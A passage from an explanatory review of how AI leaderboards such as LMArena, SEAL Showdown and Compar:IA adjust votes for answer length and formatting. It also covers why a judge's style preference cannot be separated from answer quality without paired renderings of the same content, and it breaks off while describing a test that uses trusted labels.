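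Arena does not appear to have published a trial of this kind. In April 2025, LMArena repeated that its data were observational and added that positive answers might simply be better. Its list of future work included other "emotional and psychological dimensions of style" but no trials. Arena's leaderboard changelog, which begins in July 2025, lists no randomized test of style through October 26, 2026, though it might omit a research experiment that left the leaderboard unchanged. The published coefficients all come from comparisons in which the models' own habits determined the formatting.

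### How Arena applies style control in 2026

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, as Huang, Wang and colleagues note in *RSI Arena* (2026). Arena's public release of its leaderboard history includes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version of the rankings for web development, images and video.

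Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard in August 2025. It found that style affected votes differently when models could search the web, and it made the raw ranking the default there while it studied the difference. The style coefficients may therefore describe what voters like in ordinary chat rather than in every kind of answer.

The standard adjustment still seems not to include tone or emoji, although LMArena said in April 2025 that it would soon add sentiment control to every category. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations from that spring and summer, describes the data for style control as counts of markdown and tokens. Huang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also describe Arena's method with the original four features. If sentiment is missing, a model can still gain from an enthusiastic tone on the default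 leaderboard, except for any part of the gain that comes with longer or more heavily formatted answers.

The same release of 2025 data showed that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time, but it also revealed a different influence on votes. On the redesigned site, users can continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that receive the winning answer as part of the conversation history. Gemini models won less often in these later rounds than in the first, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model.

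Arena added a term for this kind of advantage in May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new source. For two months, it had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In those votes, models did better when they had the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation, and the left-hand answer had an advantage. The regression now has a separate term for each effect. The left-hand advantage contrasts with the even split among the French voters. Arena gives no explanation in its entry, but people whose chat turns into a comparison may read the two answers less evenly than people who came to compare models.

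Arena also weights the votes so that models appearing in many comparisons don't count for more than others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), this keeps the scores unbiased however often the site selects each model. The weighting doesn't adjust for how the answers look. Arena has also replaced tied ranks with a unique rank for each model and a "rank spread," the range of places the model could occupy given the uncertainty in the scores. A rise from sixteenth to tenth in the 2024 tables is therefore not equivalent to a rise of six places today.

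### SEAL Showdown and loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for some of the same features and also for the time an answer takes to load. Scale, a company that supplies data for training AI, collects votes inside its own chat application, which occasionally invites users to compare the next answer from their current model with one from another model. Users can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, both answers appear as the models generate them, without the models' names.

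This design gives an advantage to the model that has already been taking part in the conversation, which Chatbot Arena's original format didn't do. Scale's regression includes a term for which model that is and a constant for any advantage of one side of the screen. Scale included these eight months before Arena added its own terms for position and shared maker. The style terms are the differences in token count, total number of markdown elements and loading time. Scale describes these as plain differences, whereas Arena divides its differences by the sum of the two models' values.

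Users preferred answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and, more surprisingly, slower to load. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign that the model is thinking more deeply, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. One possibility is that slower answers are sometimes better. Scale compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The thinking versions were slower and did better on difficult prompts, though these prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking much. If the extra time improves an answer, adjusting for loading time removes some of the credit the answer deserves.

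The choice of adjustments decided which model came first.

| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the raw ranking but fell to fourth after all three adjustments, mostly because its answers were long. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, but all three adjustments together moved it only to third. The likely reason is that long answers take longer to load, so loading time acts as a proxy for length when the regression has no term for length. Markdown did the same in the LMSYS analysis.

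The case for adjustment is clearer for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its answers often came through the API, the interface developers use to reach such models, without consistent markdown. Scale chose not to ask for markdown and showed voters the answers unchanged. Adjusting for markdown raised o3 from ninth to fifth. Part of its low raw rank therefore seems to reflect formatting that a developer could change with one line of instructions, rather than what o3 knows. The other two adjustments cancelled the gain in rank.

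### New estimates of Arena's four coefficients

Huang and colleagues applied Arena's method to a much smaller set of votes in October 2026, and their results suggest that evaluators should not borrow published coefficients. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a machine-learning conference and people online compared the chatbots without knowing which was which. In the second stage, the agents received the votes on their own chatbots and trained them further, and people voted again. The two regressions used 795 and 1,096 votes.

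| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | First stage (95% interval) | Second stage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Bold | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |

In the first stage, a one-standard-deviation lead in lists corresponded to about 51 Elo points, compared with 5 in the LMSYS data. The intervals from both stages lie entirely above the LMSYS value, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The voters, prompts and models all differed, and any of these could be responsible. The bold coefficient fell from 0.22 to roughly zero between the two stages, which were held within weeks of each other. With about a thousand votes and features that tend to occur together, the regression can't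 reliably separate their effects.

Style control still mattered for the ranking. NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, led the best agent-trained one by 21 points in the first stage's raw ranking and by one point after style control.

A chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most between the stages. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its adjusted score went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. Since the regression had already adjusted for length, the longer answers may have contained more that voters found useful. But the regression assumes that each equal increase in relative length changes the score by the same number of points. If voters especially dislike answers of only a few dozen tokens, this adjustment would remove too little of the penalty for short answers, and length would still explain part of the apparent improvement.

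## The French arena Compar:IA and thirteen presentation features

Arena's standard adjustment covers an answer's length and three kinds of markdown, but not the writing itself. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues published a regression on Compar:IA votes with thirteen features, including vocabulary and sentence length. They also checked whether the adjusted rankings agree better with independent tests of ability, which LMSYS's original analysis had not done, and found no clear sign of this.

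### The platform and its voters

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened Compar:IA to the public in October 2024. A visitor chats with two unnamed models side by side for as long as they like, then picks one. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*).

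Voters don't need an account, and the site doesn't record their age, job or location. They are probably not typical of the French public, since schools and universities use the site widely and it attracts people already interested in AI. Termignon and colleagues also warn that longer, more confident or chattier answers may win even when their information is no better, and that some people may vote without reading both answers carefully.

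The lack of accounts also makes the margins of error less certain. One teacher could have cast hundreds of the votes, and no one could tell from the published data. Zilinskas and colleagues treat each vote as independent, so their intervals may be too narrow. As a partial check, they resampled whole weeks of votes instead of single votes, and the main intervals hardly changed.

### What the voter had seen

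In the study, 11.2% of Compar:IA conversations continued after the vote, so a count of bold phrases over the whole conversation would include text that the voter had not yet seen. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore joined each model's messages up to the vote and measured only that text. They also removed any hidden reasoning stored with the answer. They dropped ties and kept one vote per conversation, which left 137,293 votes. In 15,552 of these, the user had written at least two messages before voting.

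They then measured thirteen features of each side's text:

- five kinds of formatting: headers, lists, bold phrases, code blocks and emoji;
- length in tokens;
- seven properties of the language: three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary variety, the average sentence length and the share of long sentences.

The regression has the same form as Arena's style control, with one term for each model and one for each feature. Some answers were too short or otherwise unsuitable for the language measures, so the full regression uses 127,092 votes on 116 models.

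### Measuring vocabulary variety

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat chased the other cat" has four different words among six, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. If the same sentence appears twice, the total doubles but the number of different words stays at four, so the ratio drops to 0.33.

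The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, avoids most of this by calculating the ratio in a short window, sliding the window along one word at a time, and averaging the results. For a text of N words and a window of n words,

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_(N−n+1)) / [n × (N − n + 1)],

where V₁ is the number of different words in the first window, V₂ the number in the second, and so on. With a window of four words, the example has three windows:

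- "the cat chased the" has three different words, a ratio of 0.75.
- "cat chased the other" has four, a ratio of 1.
- "chased the other cat" has four, a ratio of 1.

The average is 0.92. If the sentence appears twice, MATTR falls only to 0.86, while the ordinary ratio halves.

Zilinskas and colleagues used a window of 50 words. Covington's *MATTR User Manual* (2007) recommends windows of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition and larger ones for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary. The French study's measure therefore mostly reflects how little an answer repeats its words within a few sentences. Bestgen notes in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* that the measure ignores repetition farther apart than the window. Making the same point in the first and last paragraphs barely lowers an answer's score. Words near the beginning and end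 of a text also count for less because they fall into fewer windows, and this matters most for short answers.

### Three estimates for bold

The estimated effect of bold text depends heavily on which other variables are in the regression. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for an answer that is one standard deviation ahead of its opponent on each kind of formatting. Every column controls for which models wrote the answers.

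| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting | With all thirteen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The advantage of bold is about 42, 30 and 18 Elo points in the three columns. The last column uses fewer votes, but that doesn't explain its lower figure. On the same votes, bold is associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression includes only formatting and 11.0% higher odds when it includes everything.

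As in LMSYS's analysis, the estimates shrink because the features overlap. Bold, headers and lists tend to appear together, and in long answers. The 27% figure describes how answers with more bold perform, so it also reflects everything that usually accompanies bold. The 11% figure describes how they perform against answers that match them on the other twelve features. Neither figure measures the effect of adding bold to a finished answer.

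Overlap among the features makes their individual coefficients unreliable, but it has less effect on an adjustment that uses all of them. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, moving credit from one to the other hardly changes the total adjustment for a typical answer. The total can change a great deal if the adjustment leaves out a feature that voters respond to or includes one that reflects real content.

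The length coefficient is hard to interpret on its own. In the full regression, greater length is associated with only 8.3% higher odds of winning, but this figure holds the type-token ratio fixed, and longer answers normally have a lower ratio. Because the type-token ratio has a coefficient of −26.3%, it captures part of the advantage of long answers, so the 8.3% understates the whole effect of length. This is one reason not to conclude that French voters care less about length than Chatbot Arena's voters, whose length coefficient was 28% in 2024. Another is that the two studies used different scales for length.

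Some of the raw pattern comes from people's preferences for particular models. In a regression with all thirteen features but no terms for the models, more bold is associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning, and longer average sentences with 23.7% higher odds. Adding the model terms reduces these figures to 11.0% and a statistically insignificant 2.3%. Popular models write longer sentences, but a given model does not do noticeably better when its sentences are longer than usual. But a model may also use more bold in answers with more content, and the model terms can't correct for that.

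### Vocabulary variety and votes

An answer one standard deviation higher in MATTR than its opponent has 16.8% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 27 Elo points. This effect is larger than that of bold text in the full regression. It is also easier to separate from the effects of other features, because MATTR is almost uncorrelated with length in these data.

Zilinskas and colleagues tried several explanations for the advantage. French prose often repeats words such as *de* and *la*, so terse, note-like answers might score well by leaving them out. When they excluded such words, the advantage fell to 11.7%. Excluding capitalized words, a rough way to remove names, gave 13.3%, and a different measure of variety gave 12.7%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one definition of variety, although these estimates use slightly different sets of votes.

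Vocabulary variety is less clearly a nuisance variable. An answer about regional cooking that names a dozen dishes will use more varied words than one that keeps repeating "traditional ingredients," and it will also tell the reader more. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid the phrase "vocabulary richness" because technical and topic-specific terms also raise the MATTR score. A ranking that adjusts for MATTR may penalize models for being specific.

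The advantage was 16.5% among longer answers and 4.5% among shorter ones. Length followed the opposite pattern, with an advantage of 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. Extra length seems to matter most when answers are short, which gives some support to Arena's relative measure of length.

### Longer conversations and different tasks

In the full regression, the advantage of bold text fell from 15.8% when the user sent one message before voting to 3.1% when the user sent two or more. The advantage of headers fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. The advantage of vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

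Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help readers find the main points, and that these cues matter less once a voter has seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. They cite Schneider and colleagues' meta-analysis of 103 studies, in which such cues improved learning from instructional material. But the meta-analysis did not find that the benefit depended on how much learners already knew, so it does not directly support the idea that the cues matter less as a conversation continues. Users also choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully.

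The way the study counts formatting could also produce part of the drop. It adds up bold phrases over all of a model's messages, so a lead of ten phrases may come from one answer or be spread over five, and it would be less noticeable in a long conversation. MATTR is an average, so it doesn't add up across messages. The counting method can't explain the whole drop, because lists are also added up, and in the regression with formatting alone their advantage barely changed, from 9.0% to 7.8%.

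The formatting estimates also vary with the kind of task. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into task groups by keyword and fitted the formatting regression separately for each group. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
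| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
| Summary | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Math | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

Code blocks had almost no effect overall in the formatting regression, but this average combines opposite effects. They help when they serve a purpose, such as setting off a program or perhaps separating a translated text from comments about it, and they seem to hurt in ordinary writing. Adjusting for them with a single coefficient near zero therefore removes neither effect from the ranking. Bold helps in most tasks, with translation a possible exception. However, the keyword rules used to sort prompts by task are crude, and nobody has checked them against human labels for these data. About a third of the prompts fell into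 an "other" category.

### How far the ranking moves

Adjusting for all thirteen features moves 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places, and Mistral Large 2512 falls 33. GPT-5.3 rises 43 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises 28. Adjusting for formatting alone produces smaller changes, but Mistral Large still drops from third to 24th, and GPT-5.3 climbs from 45th to 27th.

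These jumps look more dramatic than the changes in score behind them. In compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, as updated in June 2026, only 36 points separated tenth place from 28th. A model whose answers are usually one standard deviation ahead on both bold text and vocabulary variety would lose about 45 points in the full adjustment. Across all models, the raw and fully adjusted scores still correlate at 0.93.

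The added features barely improve the regression's predictions. With formatting and model terms, it correctly predicts the winner in 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, compared with 64.2% with all thirteen features. The ranking can change so much because a model's score in the raw regression includes the usual benefit of its style. Style control moves that benefit from the model's score to the features, which leaves most predictions unchanged. Formatting control reverses the expected winner in only 5.3% of the comparisons.

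### Testing the rankings against outside benchmarks

If voters reward both ability and attractive formatting, removing the influence of formatting should bring the ranking closer to benchmarks that measure ability alone. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (a broad measure of capability) and tests of science, mathematics, abstract puzzles and programming. They matched only identical versions of each model and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The third column shows how much the correlation changes from the raw ranking to the one with formatting control, and the remaining columns give the correlations.

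| Benchmark | Models | Change with formatting control (95% interval) | Raw | Formatting control | All thirteen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
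| SciCode | 12 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but the interval for each change includes zero, so the data don't establish a change in either direction. The seven tests aren't independent, because each compares the same two Compar:IA rankings, often on many of the same models, so seven decreases are weaker evidence than they would be from independent tests. The full adjustment lowered six correlations and raised one, again with every interval including zero.

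Most of the tests include too few models to be conclusive. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 for fifteen unrelated models, and Huang and colleagues note that with ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to rule out chance. By that standard, even the raw ranking has no demonstrable correlation with ARC-AGI-2 or Aider Polyglot.

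The two largest comparisons are more informative, because their intervals make it unlikely that formatting control raised the correlation by more than about 0.05, at least for the models they cover. Those models do not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, two of the models that style control moves most on Compar:IA's live leaderboard. The comparison with the Epoch index therefore can't show whether these large changes were improvements.

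A second test of this kind was also inconclusive. Huang and colleagues compared votes on their ten agent-trained chatbots with the chatbots' progress on twelve capability benchmarks. Style control changed the correlation from 0.73 to 0.72 in the first stage and from 0.19 to 0.30 in the second, but ten models are too few for either difference to mean much.

#### Capability and helpfulness

More models would make these tests more precise, but the tests would still measure capability rather than helpfulness. A person who asks for advice about a difficult landlord wants a clear and considerate answer, and a model's score on graduate-level physics questions is only indirect evidence that it can give one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared arena ratings of 13 models with their scores on several groups of benchmark tasks. It found weaker agreement for some skills, such as long-document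 comprehension, partly because arena users rarely ask for such tasks.

In the first stage of their study, Huang and colleagues found an even wider spread of correlations. The votes had a correlation of 0.95 with WildBench, a set of chat prompts, but only 0.10 with one mathematics competition and −0.30 with another. WildBench's model judge may favor the same formatting as the voters, so even if WildBench seems the natural standard for helpfulness, high agreement with it would not show that style control had removed the right effects. Capability benchmarks can have nuisance variables too. One of the agent-trained chatbots scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond mostly because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required final line.

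A fall in correlation with capability benchmarks would not prove the adjustment was a mistake, either. Suppose the developers of the most capable models also train them to format heavily. Voters who cared only about formatting would then produce a ranking that agreed fairly well with the benchmarks. Removing the influence of formatting would reduce that agreement, even though it corrected a real bias.

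Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with LMArena's. Controlling for formatting raised all four correlations, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval includes zero. The largest increase was with LMArena's style-controlled French ranking. Removing the same influence from two rankings may make them agree more, whether or not that influence was a bias.

### Two readings of the adjustment

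The results fit two explanations. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias. Or better models may structure their answers more clearly as part of answering better, and style control then removes useful information about quality. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that they can't determine from their data how much each contributes. Models that use more formatting on average do tend to have higher raw scores, with a correlation of 0.60, but both explanations predict this.

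They therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its rank depends on the measured presentation features, and publishing both avoids implying that either is the true one. They also ask arena operators to state what an adjustment removes, since controlling for length may also remove some credit for completeness. Finally, they recommend experiments that vary the formatting of identical content.

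Compar:IA's live leaderboard already lets visitors turn style control on or off, and it is on by default. When Zilinskas and colleagues checked on July 27, 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. They consider this order more plausible for anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to lead, but not independent evidence, because that expectation comes from other evaluations. Some surprises remained, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite placing fourth in both rankings, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

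## When a presentation effect can be separated from quality

The Compar:IA votes don't show whether formatting sways voters or merely accompanies better answers. Xu and colleagues prove that in one common kind of evaluation, no number of comparisons could settle the question. An evaluator can get the missing information by showing the judge the same content in two presentations, or by using labels from a source that doesn't share the judge's taste in presentation.

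### Omitted-variable bias

Take a set of answers to one question, some plain and some elaborate. Write θ for an answer's quality, and let x be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. If the judge favors elaborate answers by an amount c, then, leaving aside the order term, the log-odds that A beats B are

θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B).

An evaluator who ignores style fits only one score per answer. Xu and colleagues prove that as comparisons accumulate, these scores approach θ + cx instead of the quality θ. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the missing variable's effect ends up in the remaining coefficients. If c is 1, an elaborate answer of quality 1.5 gets a score of 2.5 and ranks above a plain answer of quality 2. More votes narrow the margin of error around 2.5 without moving the score toward 1.5.

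Xu and colleagues measured the damage using sets of 30 Moon overviews from their collection. They defined an overview's quality as its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. In half of the overviews, they added a clause to every statement that sounded authoritative but contained no information. They assigned these clauses almost independently of quality and made exactly five overviews in each set entirely correct. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a ranking that ignored style recovered only half of the five correct overviews, and more comparisons didn't help. Adding a term for elaboration raised the share to 82%.

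Four other model judges that favored elaborate overviews showed gains of 20 to 27 percentage points. The average gain of 24 points across all five judges is significant (p = 0.0005), but only two of them had enough sets for a significant result on their own. Seven stronger judges found all five correct overviews without any adjustment. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred brevity, the adjustment lowered the share from 93% to 87%.

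### Three answers that fit any style effect

The regression could not have measured the judge's preference for elaboration, although these gains suggest that it did. A set of three answers, where A is plain and B and C are elaborate, is enough to show this.

| Style effect c | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C | Quality plus style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
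| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

The verdicts depend only on the totals in the last column, which are the same in every row. Whatever the style effect, A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, and each beats C 73% of the time. No pattern of votes can therefore show which row is correct, even though the rows differ on quality. A is the best answer if the style effect is 1, ties with B if it is 0, and is one point worse than B if it is −1.

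The same thing happens with any number of answers. Choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from the style effect. The log-odds become

(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B).

Every δ cancels, so the probability of each comparison's outcome stays the same. Repeating comparisons, choosing different pairs or showing both orders therefore cannot separate θ from cx. The data identify only the sum θ + cx, up to an arbitrary zero point, and the order term. The order term is identifiable because order can vary while the two answers stay the same.

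The regression in the Moon experiment still returned a single value of c because it included a mild penalty on large coefficients, which breaks the tie among equally good fits by selecting the one with the qualities closest together. In effect, the regression subtracts the average total of the plain answers from that of the elaborate ones and attributes nearly all of the difference to the judge's bias. For the three answers above, this gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the adjusted qualities are 2, 2.5 and 1.5. If the true style effect is 1, the adjustment ranks B above A, although A is a full point better.

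The method therefore assumes that elaborate and plain answers are equally good on average. It worked on the Moon overviews because the researchers had built them to meet this assumption. In the same experiment, a simpler method that subtracted the part of each score predicted by length recovered as many of the best overviews as the full regression.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an old problem in statistics, where researchers have proposed several assumptions to resolve it. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) requires the part of the scores that the features don't explain to be uncorrelated with those features, much as the penalty does. Fan, Hou and Yu (2024), in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*, assume instead that the features fully explain the scores of all but a few items. That assumption would be strange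 for answers described only by their formatting, since it would mean that most of them differ in nothing else that affects their scores.

### Why arenas can estimate a style coefficient

An arena avoids this exact ambiguity because it scores models, and a model's style varies from answer to answer. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that an item's score can absorb any feature that stays constant for that item, while a feature that varies between comparisons adds information.

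Suppose two models each win half of their comparisons with each other when neither answer has headings, but the first wins 60% when only its answer has them. The models' strengths are the same in both situations, so the regression attributes the difference to headings, with a coefficient of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

As with length and bold text, this coefficient includes the effect of better content if a model adds headings mainly when it has a lot of useful material to organize. If voters' taste for headings is worth 0.1 and the better content that comes with them is worth 0.3, the regression estimates a coefficient of 0.4. More votes will make that estimate more precise but won't separate the two effects. The adjustment then takes almost 70 Elo points from a model that nearly always uses headings, relative to a rival that rarely does, even though only about 17 of those points came from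 voters' taste. If a model instead uses headings to make weak answers look better, the estimate is too small, and the adjustment leaves some of the advantage from headings in place.

Huang and colleagues define the adjusted score as a prediction of votes between answers that don't differ in style. Such comparisons may be unusual for a model that formats heavily, since its plain answers may mostly be replies to short factual questions. Zilinskas and colleagues describe the adjusted score as the preference that remains after accounting for the measured features, and warn that it "should not be read as pure skill."

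### Showing the same content in two styles

Paired rendering resolves the ambiguity by giving two versions of an answer the same quality. If the judge compares an elaborate version with a plain version of the same content, the log-odds are

θ − θ + c(1 − 0) = c,

plus or minus the order term. In the example with three answers, the evaluator could add an elaborate version of A. If it beats the plain version 73% of the time, c is 1. If it wins half the time, c is 0. It is no longer possible to raise the quality of elaborate answers and lower c to compensate, because the plain and elaborate versions of A must keep the same quality.

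Xu and colleagues tested this with four open-weight model judges. They wrote a plain and an elaborate version of each Moon overview and collected verdicts on every pair in both orders. They analyzed the verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with a single quality for both. For each possible value of c, they refitted the qualities and calculated how probable the observed verdicts were.

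They report the differences in nats, the unit of log-likelihood for natural logarithms. A difference of 1 nat means that one value of c makes the verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as another, and a difference of 10 nats means about 22,000 times as probable. The last two rows of the table give the difference between the best and worst values of c that lie within one unit of the estimate.

| Overviews, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
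|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in each set | 240 | 870 | 2,450 | 6,320 |
| Nats with a separate quality for each version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nats with one quality for both versions | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

With separate qualities, the verdicts contained no evidence about c in any of 48 sets, even after the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. When qualities were shared, the largest sets provided 172.7 nats of evidence, enough to make one value of c about 10⁷⁵ times as well supported as another. A strong penalty can still pull the estimate toward zero, by 0.66 in the most extreme setting Xu and colleagues tried. This is ordinary shrinkage, which weakens as the penalty does, whereas the unpaired analysis gives no estimate without a penalty.

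These figures measure how precisely the verdicts determine c if the two versions are equally good. If the elaborate version is clearer or more informative, the estimate of c will include that extra quality, and the evaluator will be very confident in it even though it is wrong.

Human raters can check whether two versions of an answer are equally good. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes tests that kept the body of an answer identical and changed only an attached marker, such as an appeal to authority or popular opinion. Human raters scored the answers for factual accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality. Failing to find a difference could mean only that the sample was too small, so the researchers used equivalence tests, which look for positive evidence that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. For all four kinds of marker, any shift in the human ratings was smaller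 than 0.30 points. A model judge lowered its scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points for the same markers, so a loss of quality that people could see doesn't explain the drop.

The estimated effect, like an order term, may not carry over to other kinds of answers. For example, a judge may reward elaboration in overviews of the Moon but not in proofs or apologies.

### Where the adjustment helped and where it hurt

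Most existing datasets have no paired renderings, so Xu and colleagues also tried adjusting for presentation on three datasets without them, with mixed results. The figures for LLMBar are the share of pairs on which the verdict agreed with a human label, and those for the other two datasets are the share of the best answers that the ranking recovered.

| Dataset | Standard of quality | Before | After |
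|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor subset | Human labels | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual subset | Human labels | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural subset | Human labels | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Human ratings | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 rankings | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The Neighbor and Manual subsets of LLMBar are adversarial, meaning their designers made the worse answer superficially attractive. In the Neighbor subset, the human labels favored the longer answer in only 13% of pairs, but the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose it in 40%. In the Natural subset, the judge chose the longer answer about as often as the human labels favored it, and the adjustment made almost no difference.

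The gain on Neighbor confirms that length misled the judge on these pairs, but it isn't good evidence that the adjustment would improve an ordinary evaluation. Always choosing the shorter answer would agree with the human labels on about 87% of these pairs, so the adjusted verdicts could reach 86% without using the judge's assessment of content.

On SummEval, people tended to give longer summaries higher ratings, so removing the judge's apparent preference for length also removed some credit for real quality. The comparison covered only 20 articles, and chance may account for part of the drop in agreement with the human ratings. Nectar, a set of prompts with seven ranked answers each, is harder to interpret. GPT-4 supplied the rankings and tends to favor detail, so correcting a bias toward detail would also reduce agreement with them.

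On LLMBar, Xu and colleagues fitted the adjustment to human labels and tested it on held-out pairs, so the regression could learn from the labels whether length was a good or bad sign. On SummEval and Nectar, they used no labels and had to assume that quality was unrelated to length. The contrast between LLMBar and the other two datasets therefore comes partly from the labels, and not only from how misleading length was.

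#### When benefit turns to harm

Xu and colleagues tested how wrong the assumption can be before the adjustment does harm. They simulated verdicts from a judge with a known style effect and varied the correlation between quality and style. The benefit of adjusting fell steadily as the correlation rose, and in their main simulation adjusting became harmful at a correlation of about 0.45.

That figure is not a general threshold. In other simulations, the crossing point ranged from 0.22, when the judge's style effect was 0.5, to 0.60, when the effect was 3. If the judge is strongly biased, removing the bias can be worthwhile even when some real quality is removed with it, but if the bias is mild, even a small loss of quality can outweigh the benefit. The crossing point was also 0.22 in sets of 15 answers, compared with 0.50 in sets of 30.

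The simulations also included an unbiased judge. For that judge, adjusting for style lowered the share of best answers recovered from 86% to 79%, because the regression estimated an effect that didn't exist. An evaluator can't calculate the correlation from the verdicts alone, because that requires knowing the quality of the answers.

### A test with a few trusted labels

Xu and colleagues propose a test for whether to adjust for style. The evaluator obtains trusted verdicts on a small number of pairs, from people or a stronger judge, and ranks the answers with and without the style term. The evaluator keeps the adjustment only if the adjusted ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the unadjusted one.

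They tried this with five judges on 60 sets of answers. For each set, they redrew the trusted pairs 100 times, which gave 6,000 decisions for each number of labels. Style was unrelated to quality in some sets and a legitimate sign of quality in others.

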